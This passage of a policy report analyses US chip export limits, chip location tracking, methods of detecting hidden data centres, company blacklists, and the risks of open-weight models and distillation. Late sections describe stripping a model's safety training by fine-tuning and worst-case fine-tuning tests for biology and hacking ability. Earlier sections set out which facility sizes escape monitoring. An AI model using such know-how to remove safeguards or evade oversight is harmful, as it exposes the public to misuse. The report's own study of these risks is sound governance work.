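That is about seven times the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI reported for GPT-3 in 2020. DeepSeek said that the final training of V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so 757 chips would need about five months to repeat it. The same chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after 13 months, and would need four years to match the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024.

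The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a new frontier model in one rented data centre. The company could still train a model similar to the best open model of late 2024, or fine-tune a much stronger model that someone else has released. The limit is also less than half of what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence.

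The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, but BIS does not add up what one developer rents from unconnected data centres. If the developer trained a single model across several data centres, those data centres would probably count as linked. But each operator might know only about its own part, and a seller cannot pass on information that its customer doesn't have.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

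The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. BIS issued the rule even though the bill has not become law. A company challenging the rule in court could cite BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity was not an export.

BIS also now says that some rentals were already illegal under a rule from October 2023, which it reads as covering any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review openly doubts that the rule covered these data centres.

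Congress may settle the matter through the AI Overwatch Act. The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the bill. Nvidia says it supports giving the rule explicit legal authority.

By early December the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, and data centres with existing Chinese customers still had more than two months to apply for a licence. It is too early to know whether Chinese developers have lost access to any chips. Licence decisions after February will be better evidence than the text of the rule, because a case-by-case policy can amount to a near-ban or a formality in practice.

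### Where did the chip go?

Customer checks work only at data centres that cooperate. A smuggled chip may end up at one that doesn't, and the seller will not find out unless it can locate the chip.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to reply to a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows that the right chip replied. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther from the server than *v* × *t* / 2.

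Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of the round trip corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, and a server there sends it a message and receives a reply within 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within about 200 kilometres, or 300 if the signal travelled at the speed of light in empty space. The Chinese coast is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds even at that speed.

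Errors in this measurement can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Indirect cables, busy networks and slow processing all add delay, and each extra millisecond can increase the estimated distance by up to 100 kilometres. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is bad. Checks from several servers can narrow the area, though not to a single building. In the Singapore example, the 200-kilometre circle also includes part of Malaysia and some Indonesian islands. That hardly matters if the aim is to keep the chip out of China, but the same circle around Hanoi would include Chinese territory, because the border is less than 200 kilometres away.

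Ansari considers the software version of this method close to practical use. He cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that it would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could hold the key. But if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, and Ansari thinks strong protection against physical tampering still needs research. He argues that tampering need not be impossible as long as inspectors can tell that it has happened.

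A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond. This can happen for innocent reasons, such as repairs, so an authority needs a rule for how long a chip may go without responding before someone has to inspect it in person.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland expected the final Chip Security Act to make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Her sources said the three chip bills had changed little in the negotiations.

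In the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, location checks were only one of several options that the Commerce Department could choose from. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections of facilities, written assurances from companies, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online. These options differ greatly in strength. Written assurances, for example, are weak because a smuggler can sign one too.

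The committee's text refers to "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners can prepare if they know when inspectors are coming, and that nuclear inspectors therefore also make visits at random or at short notice. The Commerce Department could fix this problem without new legislation, since the bill doesn't forbid surprise visits.

The deadlines are also long. The department would have a year to introduce the first requirements, or until December 2027 if the bill becomes law this month. An earlier draft allowed 180 days. Better mechanisms could take up to four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and another two to require them. The requirement would apply when a chip was exported or transferred, so it might not cover chips that were already abroad and were not moved.

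### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

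Nvidia's later actions support Foster. On 30 November the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. American officials could use the results in audits. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

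The industry's objection may still be right about tracking customers who try to hide where their chips are. Nvidia already has software that reports the location of an honest customer's chips, so that much is feasible. It is less clear whether the software would catch a dishonest customer. When Reuters asked Nvidia about an earlier version of the tool, the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

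Fleet Intelligence also covers few chips so far. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000, while Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Even if every chip in the programme were in that count, they would make up only about 0.5 percent of it. The new requirement should raise this share, but Nvidia chose which customers it applies to and could change its mind. A legal requirement would cover other chip makers too.

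Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would make a smuggled chip much less useful, whereas a location check only reveals that it is missing. Ansari describes designs in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 percent of its normal performance, but says such hardware still needs research. Chips with this feature would also take years to replace those already in use.

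### China's objections

Beijing denounced the American bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It had already objected specifically to tracking. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a "backdoor" through which outsiders could track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

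The complaint is partly a bargaining position, since Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But the worry is reasonable, because a foreign government that can switch off a country's data centres has a powerful threat in any dispute. Ansari expects many states to reject that arrangement. A location check alone gives the foreign government much less control, but a buyer may doubt that the chip allows nothing more.

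China can't block location checks on chips in Malaysia, where the American bills would have most of their effect, but it can tell its own companies not to buy tracked chips, as it has discouraged purchases of the H20. Chinese developers would then use more Huawei chips, which would not report their location to the US government.

### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Location checks help only with chips that take part in them. To find the rest, an authority has to look for traces of the chips or the buildings that hold them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for international agreements on AI and asked at what facility size each detection method stops working. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

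Monitoring can naturally start with sales records, because so few companies make the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses that attract little attention. But a million chips could fill more than 1,000 clusters of the size the November rule allows, so sales records alone can't rule out a secret project.

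Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house just 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking only for the largest sites.

Satellite images can help find large data centres because these need a lot of cooling equipment for their size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Such equipment stands out on a small building. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none below.

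At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container.

Electricity records have a similar limit, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw a high and steady load day and night, as large data centres do. Investigators looking for sites that use 10 megawatts might have a few hundred or a few thousand to check worldwide. At 0.1 megawatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres and millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much power. A state could also generate its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and some naval reactors produce more.

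Insiders can report hidden chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, recommends secure reporting channels for whistleblowers, along with money or asylum. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate has passed a bill that would offer the same percentages for reports of chip smuggling and require BIS to start investigating credible reports within 60 days. Such a reward could work well against commercial smugglers, because they employ drivers, brokers and accountants who could report them. It would be less tempting to an engineer in a military laboratory whose family lives in the same country.

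If any of these methods identifies a building, inspectors still have to get inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests following the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a facility with its design documents. In a data centre, this could expose rooms that the operator left off the plans. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, which the other member cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right, which suggests that states are reluctant to demand inspections even when they have the power to do so.

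| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply records | Who bought chips and other data-centre equipment | Trade data usable now; chip registries near practical use | Owners can resell chips, and older sales may lack records |
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Usable now, without the other state's consent | Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings |
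| Power use | Large, steady demand for electricity | Usable now for rough detection | Other industries have similar demand |
| Inspections | What is inside a known building | Usable now | Inspectors need a location and a right to enter |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Projects of any size, at least in principle | Usable within a year | Small or loyal teams may have nobody who talks |

The methods work better together, because hiding a building from satellites does not hide its invoices or staff. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, but that concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 can't be ruled out. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better than its author could with public images.

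The November rule's limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s, but detection becomes unreliable below 10,000. BIS can enforce the rule at data centres that keep honest records and want to buy more chips from Nvidia. A data centre with 5,000 smuggled chips could have more than six times the limit without looking unusual from above.

Koopmanschap and Barten also find that the problem of hidden chips would shrink if authorities tracked every new chip from the factory onwards. They think this would be technically feasible because only a few companies can make advanced chips. Investigators would then need to find only the chips made before tracking began, which would gradually wear out and become obsolete. Starting before millions more chips are made would leave fewer to find.

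### Why smaller and scattered training is hard to monitor

All these methods work best when dangerous models need thousands of chips in one place, and that is becoming less true. If better techniques make training three times as efficient each year, as assumed earlier, then two years from now, 90 days of training on 757 H100s will achieve what would take 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. That is above the EU's current threshold for systemic risk, but the developer would have stayed within BIS's limit. BIS could lower the limit every year, but it would then have to supervise many more ordinary customers.

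Location checks also become less effective as the number of chips needed for a useful cluster falls, even if the checks are just as accurate. A system that loses track of 1 percent of a million chips has lost 10,000. That is half a cluster if a useful cluster needs 20,000 chips, but ten clusters if it needs 1,000.

Computing facilities become harder to detect as chips become more energy-efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need less than 1 megawatt after five years, and at that size its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's.

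Developers can also divide training among distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so this is not yet evidence that anyone could train a frontier model this way. But if the method scales up, satellite images of every site could show nothing unusual, and each data centre could truthfully report that the developer was a small customer.

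Research needs even less computing power than training. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 with less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wants to build a frontier model must eventually run bigger tests, which are easier to notice.

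A threshold on training compute misses developers who avoid large training runs by fine-tuning or distilling models, or who use more computing power on each answer instead of on training.

### What stays out of sight

Monitoring is probably most useful against a company that secretly trains an undeclared model in a rented data centre. The data centre's bills would show the chip-hours. If the law or the certificate gave an auditor access to those bills, the auditor could compare them with the company's declarations and would have a good chance of noticing a missing model. The November rule does not provide for this check, since it is meant to identify Chinese customers and does not cover whether American or European customers keep their safety promises.

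A developer under another state's law loses access to some rented chips but keeps whatever chips it has at home. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model needs so few chips that they would fall below any realistic threshold. A state programme may need so many chips that the site housing them is visible from space, but other governments would have to persuade that state to let inspectors in or find another way to respond.

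Monitoring can also fail at a well-run data centre, because the provider may know who the customer is, where the chips are and how many hours they ran without knowing whether the model trained on them is dangerous.

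## What do blacklists and sanctions on named companies achieve?

A government that suspects a company of diverting chips or helping a foreign army can act against it by name, without first finding out what models it trains. The United States keeps several lists for this purpose, with quite different prohibitions.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The Entity List restricts what a company can receive. Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, vote on each addition. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They don't have to prove that it broke a law. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes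 a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep it on the list.

Once a company is on the list, anyone sending it goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, and BIS usually reviews applications under a presumption of denial. The listing restricts only what is sent to the company, so Americans may still buy its products or download its models.

BIS has used the list on AI developers, including Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) in January 2025. TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* describes a further round that March, which included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that builds large models. The other American lists work differently:

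| Measure | What it forbids | Use on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce) | Sending the company controlled goods, software or technology without a licence | Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, 2025 |
| Blocking sanctions (Treasury) | Nearly all dealings with Americans, whose banks must freeze the company's assets | No leading model developer, as far as is publicly known |
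| Investment ban (Treasury) | American trading in the company's listed shares and bonds | SenseTime, 2021 |
| Procurement ban (Pentagon) | Defense Department contracts with the company | Alibaba and Baidu, 2026 |

The US Treasury banned American investment in SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company that now also builds language models, just before it was due to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. SenseTime postponed the listing, then completed it later that month with money from other investors.

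The procurement ban is based on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The June 2026 edition, published in the Federal Register as *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), includes Alibaba and Baidu because of their links to Chinese state bodies. Losing the Pentagon's business is unlikely to matter much to either company, but the label may deter other customers.

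### Subsidiaries and the affiliates rule

Listing a company has traditionally left its legally separate subsidiaries free to trade. TechRepublic reports that after BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023, Intel, IBM and other American companies soon resumed business with its subsidiaries. When BIS listed another server maker, Sugon, in 2019, Sugon executives started a new company, Nettrix, with Sugon's technology and customers. BIS did not list Nettrix and six Inspur subsidiaries until March 2025.

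The affiliates rule, which BIS published in September 2025, extends a listing to any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that BIS adds up the stakes, so two listed companies with 30 and 20 percent are enough. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed developer owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, the rule covers C, even though the developer's indirect stake in C is only a quarter.

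The rule depends on ownership, so it would not cover a company in which a listed developer kept a 49 percent stake and controlled the board. It would also not cover a company like Nettrix if the executives who left to start it owned it themselves.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks. The United States suspended it in November 2025 in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS has since extended the suspension by two months to match the two countries' trade truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) says the requirements will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again. Until then, BIS has to list subsidiaries one by one, as it did with nine companies related to Zhipu.

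### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. That would be at most about 153,000 chips at the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier for smuggling cases. Renting chips in Southeast Asia to a Chinese company was largely legal at the time, but the American authorities suspected that Megaspeed had also sent chips to China.

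U.S. authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

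Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged the company. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time, including a unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips. The official reason for all seven listings is a "significant risk" of diversion, a much weaker claim than saying that any of the companies had diverted chips.

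Nvidia had an obvious interest in keeping a large customer, but it stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before the government restricted other suppliers' sales to the company. During that time, a supplier that could not see Nvidia's list or the government's file would have had less reason to refuse an order from Megaspeed. The standard of proof for a listing is low, so it is hard to blame the delay on a lack of evidence. Investigators sometimes avoid a listing so as not to alert a suspect, but losing its main supplier had presumably already alerted Megaspeed.

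Political pressure is a better explanation for the timing. BIS had listed nobody since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*. In mid-November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal that involved a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect her of spying for China, and Beijing calls the suspicion groundless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then complained publicly that Commerce had still not listed Megaspeed, and the listing followed within two weeks of the first news reports. According to Hendrix, Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the Senate hearing in December that Commerce had reportedly muzzled its investigators. Nobody has established that, but enforcement that speeds up after a scandal will miss companies that stay out of the news.

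The listing may also have a gap. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, pointed out that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends a listing to many foreign goods made with American technology. He argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's processors, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, Megaspeed faces a presumption of denial for the best chips, and the omission matters mainly for slower ones.

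### Zhipu after its listing

BIS listed Zhipu on 16 January 2025, saying that the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* calls Zhipu the first Chinese developer of large language models on the list. Geopolitechs also says that Zhipu received the Footnote 4 label, but the company's entry in the published rule has no such footnote.

Eight months earlier, Zhipu had become the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul safety commitments publicly. BIS did not accuse it of unsafe development, and the listing did not set safety conditions that Zhipu could meet to get off the list. A company can therefore cooperate with a safety scheme, at least on paper, and still be blacklisted for unrelated reasons. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would "not materially affect our business".

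Its record since then mostly supports the second claim. About six months after the listing, it released GLM-4.5, an open-weight model. An opinion article, Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), presented the model as proof that export restrictions were counterproductive and stressed that it ran on only eight Nvidia H20 chips. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and six months is too short to test a listing, because a developer can train on chips it obtained beforehand.

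The evidence from 2026 is stronger. In January, Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and within days announced that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 없어도 된다"…中 지푸AI, 화웨이 칩만으로 '두뇌' 만들었다* (2026) reports that Zhipu's share price rose by more than 80 percent after it officially announced its partnership with Huawei. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 led rankings of open-weight models in June.

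James describes GLM-5.2 as powered by Huawei chips, which leaves open whether Zhipu used them for all of the training. Training a frontier language model is much more demanding than training an image generator. In December, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that "the real benchmark going forward" would be models trained fully on domestic chips (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on China's technology industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Huawei's systems could sustain long training runs.

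Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, but its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, was due that month and is late. An anonymous source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to American companies' safeguards against distillation, and that the new limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Neither obstacle depends on Zhipu being blacklisted.

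### What does a listing cost a developer?

Zhipu has succeeded despite the listing, but nobody knows what it would have achieved without it. The listing probably did little additional harm at first. In January 2025 every Chinese developer already faced a presumption of denial for advanced chips, so listing Zhipu mostly added restrictions on lesser items, such as slower chips and software. The difference grew a year later, when BIS began to consider H200 exports to China case by case. Other Chinese developers then had some chance of a licence, while officials were still supposed to refuse Zhipu because it was listed.

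A listed developer can also rent chips from companies that BIS has not listed. Alibaba and Tencent, which both run large clouds, are among Zhipu's investors.

BIS had not listed Moonshot AI by the end of November. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it relied heavily on rented chips abroad, and that losing all of them could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to 12 or more. The forecast is anonymous, but it suggests that a rule covering every Chinese company can set back an unlisted developer more than a listing has set back Zhipu.

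Giving the model away further reduces the harm to a blacklisted developer. A developer that sells access to its model needs chips to serve every customer, and a shortage soon becomes visible. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, it admitted that its service was very slow. But as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* points out, other companies with more chips can host an open model. The model therefore still spreads, though the developer may earn little from those users.

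Listings can hurt a company much more when it sells hardware. Huawei needs a new processor for every phone it sells, whereas Zhipu doesn't have to supply anything for another download of GLM-5.2. BIS listed Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC's factories the next year. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because the pressure had led it to sell its Honor phone business.

### The listings that Washington held back

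*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a June 2026 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says the interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025. Commerce had not published the listings, according to the report, because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services and of trying to obtain American chips through shell companies. Dozens of the other companies had allegedly sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

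This weakens deterrence, because a listing deters a company only if it expects misconduct to lead to one and good conduct to avoid one. DeepSeek's case suggests that a company can escape listing if relations between the two governments are delicate enough. The list also becomes more out of date the longer the pause lasts. Philip Luck of CSIS compared listing companies to whack-a-mole, because new suppliers keep appearing.

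The decision can reasonably be defended, because American factories need Chinese rare earths and a hundred listings at once might have ended the truce that kept them available. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, welcomed the reported pause as "a positive signal". But if Washington withholds listings in exchange for rare earths, developers learn to watch the trade talks and have little reason to think that better conduct would protect them.

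### Do sanctions change behaviour?

Research on sanctions mostly concerns states, and scholars disagree about how often they work. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) scored 204 episodes from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a product of at least 9 as a success, and 34 percent of the episodes qualified. Sanctions with modest demands succeeded about half the time, while those meant to weaken a state's military succeeded 31 percent of the time.

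Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) re-examined the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition of the study and accepted only five. In 18 of the others, he argued, force had decided the outcome, and in eight the target never conceded. On his count the success rate falls from 35 percent to 4 percent. Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, replied in 1998 that Pape expected sanctions to work alone, when governments nearly always combine them with other pressure. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a success. For AI, Elliott's standard seems more useful, because nobody expects a listing to replace chip controls.

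Both counts may understate the power of threats. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that many targets give in before sanctions begin, so the sanctions governments impose tend to be the hard cases. A threat works only if the target knows about it and knows how to avoid the sanction. DeepSeek got neither a public warning nor a list of conditions. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a more promising case, in which BIS removed a Chinese company from the list after commitments to improve its compliance with export rules. The removal came in November 2025, just as the trade truce began, so diplomacy may have helped too.

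The evidence on whether sanctions work better when states act together is also divided. Early studies found that sanctions by several states worked no better than those by one. *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) used a larger dataset and found that joint sanctions succeeded more often. One explanation for the earlier result is that governments recruit allies mainly for difficult cases. The United States has unusual power to act alone on chips because its rules apply to foreign factories, but it can't stop a third country from renting out Chinese-made chips or using a free model.

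Sanctions on a company may also have less effect if its government protects it. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2020) found that sanctioned Russian companies did worse than similar companies, but that strategically important ones did better than other sanctioned companies, apparently because the state protected them. China has good reasons to protect a leading AI developer too, and state funds have already invested in Zhipu.

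### The case for listings

A listing can be worthwhile even if the company never changes its behaviour. It forces the company to buy through intermediaries, who charge for the risk, and to spend time adapting its software to other chips. These burdens matter most for companies with few alternatives, such as a small chip broker without state backing.

Listing a company also warns suppliers. An American manufacturer has probably heard of DeepSeek, but it may know nothing about a trading company in Kuala Lumpur. One of Reuters' sources thought listing lesser-known companies was even more important for this reason. After BIS listed Megaspeed, Malaysia's government said it would tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. An American listing can thus prompt another government to restrict services that the listing doesn't cover.

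The Entity List also affects banks, because a bank that knowingly finances an illegal export can itself break the export rules. In 2024, BIS advised banks to check customers against its lists. Blocking sanctions would also freeze a company's money, which the Entity List doesn't do. They would put much more pressure on a developer, since most international banks need access to dollars, but they would also disrupt its ordinary customers and provoke Beijing more.

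### The risk that listings leave

A listing leaves a developer with its existing chips, staff and trained models, and gives outsiders no right to inspect them. If the developer switches to Huawei's chips, the US government has less to withhold next time.

A listing barely affects people who modify released models, and a military laboratory can still get chips from its own government. A covert project can buy through a new company that nobody has listed yet.

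Listings are most useful against known intermediaries that supply other people's projects, but governments need to act quickly. Each month between suspicion and listing gives the intermediary time to buy more chips, and listing it does not recover chips that have already reached an unknown data centre.

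## What can be done about models that are released, copied or stolen?

Governments use chip controls, monitoring and blacklists to stop developers from training capable models. These measures do much less to stop someone who already has a model's weights, because running or adapting a model takes far less compute than training it.

DeepSeek's V3 gives an idea of the difference. Training takes about 6 operations per active weight for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

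6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Fine-tuning V3 on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 80 books, takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1.5 million times less than its original training. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, one H100 could do that arithmetic in an hour and a half. Memory is more of a constraint. V3's weights fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and an H100 holds 80, so loading the model takes nine chips and adapting it takes somewhat more. Even Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit on 18 H100s at half a byte per parameter, and the November rule on remote access lets a data centre provide its Chinese customers with 757.

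A developer can skip most of the training by downloading published weights, using another model's answers to copy its abilities, or stealing weights.

### What a certifier can ask for before release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it after release, watch for misuse and close accounts. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls, because other people run the copies on their own hardware. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that nobody can then detect a user who is working on chemical or biological weapons.

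Deleting the original files doesn't help once other people have copies. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already copied the weights and started building on them.

A certifier therefore has to act before a model is published. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests is of little use if users can retrain it, so the certifier should retrain the model to be as harmful as possible and then measure what it can do.

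Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the test. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. A certifier could require every open-weight developer to run such a test. However, an attacker with better data or methods might make the model more capable than the test shows.

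Safeguards that a developer adds at the end of training are usually easy to remove. Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added later could withstand, with no detectable loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3. Filtering also probably suits biology better than hacking, because it is hard to remove the skills for breaking into software without losing those for writing it.

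A certificate could also require staged release. The developer would first offer the model from its own servers for a few months, fix the problems that users found, and only then publish the weights.

### Could the United States keep Chinese open models out?

Some American politicians want to restrict Chinese models by law. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would keep these models out of federal agencies. A harsher bill, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, would ban imports of Chinese AI technology.

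The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led to talk of sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property after speculation that Moonshot, the model's developer, had used American companies' work to train it, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) warns that imposing blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American companies that have already built products on Chinese open models, presumably including whether they could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

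A ban makes some sense if the worry is that Chinese models contain hidden flaws, or that American businesses will come to depend on them. It would do very little to prevent catastrophic misuse, because a criminal wouldn't obey it and could download the weights from a server abroad. China's draft export rules could have more effect, since Beijing can stop a Chinese developer before it publishes the weights.

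### What distillation transfers

DeepSeek has shown how much a model can learn from another's answers. In January 2025 it fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples generated by its own models. One of these, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, then solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for DeepSeek's much larger R1. When DeepSeek instead trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by trial and error, the model solved only 47 percent.

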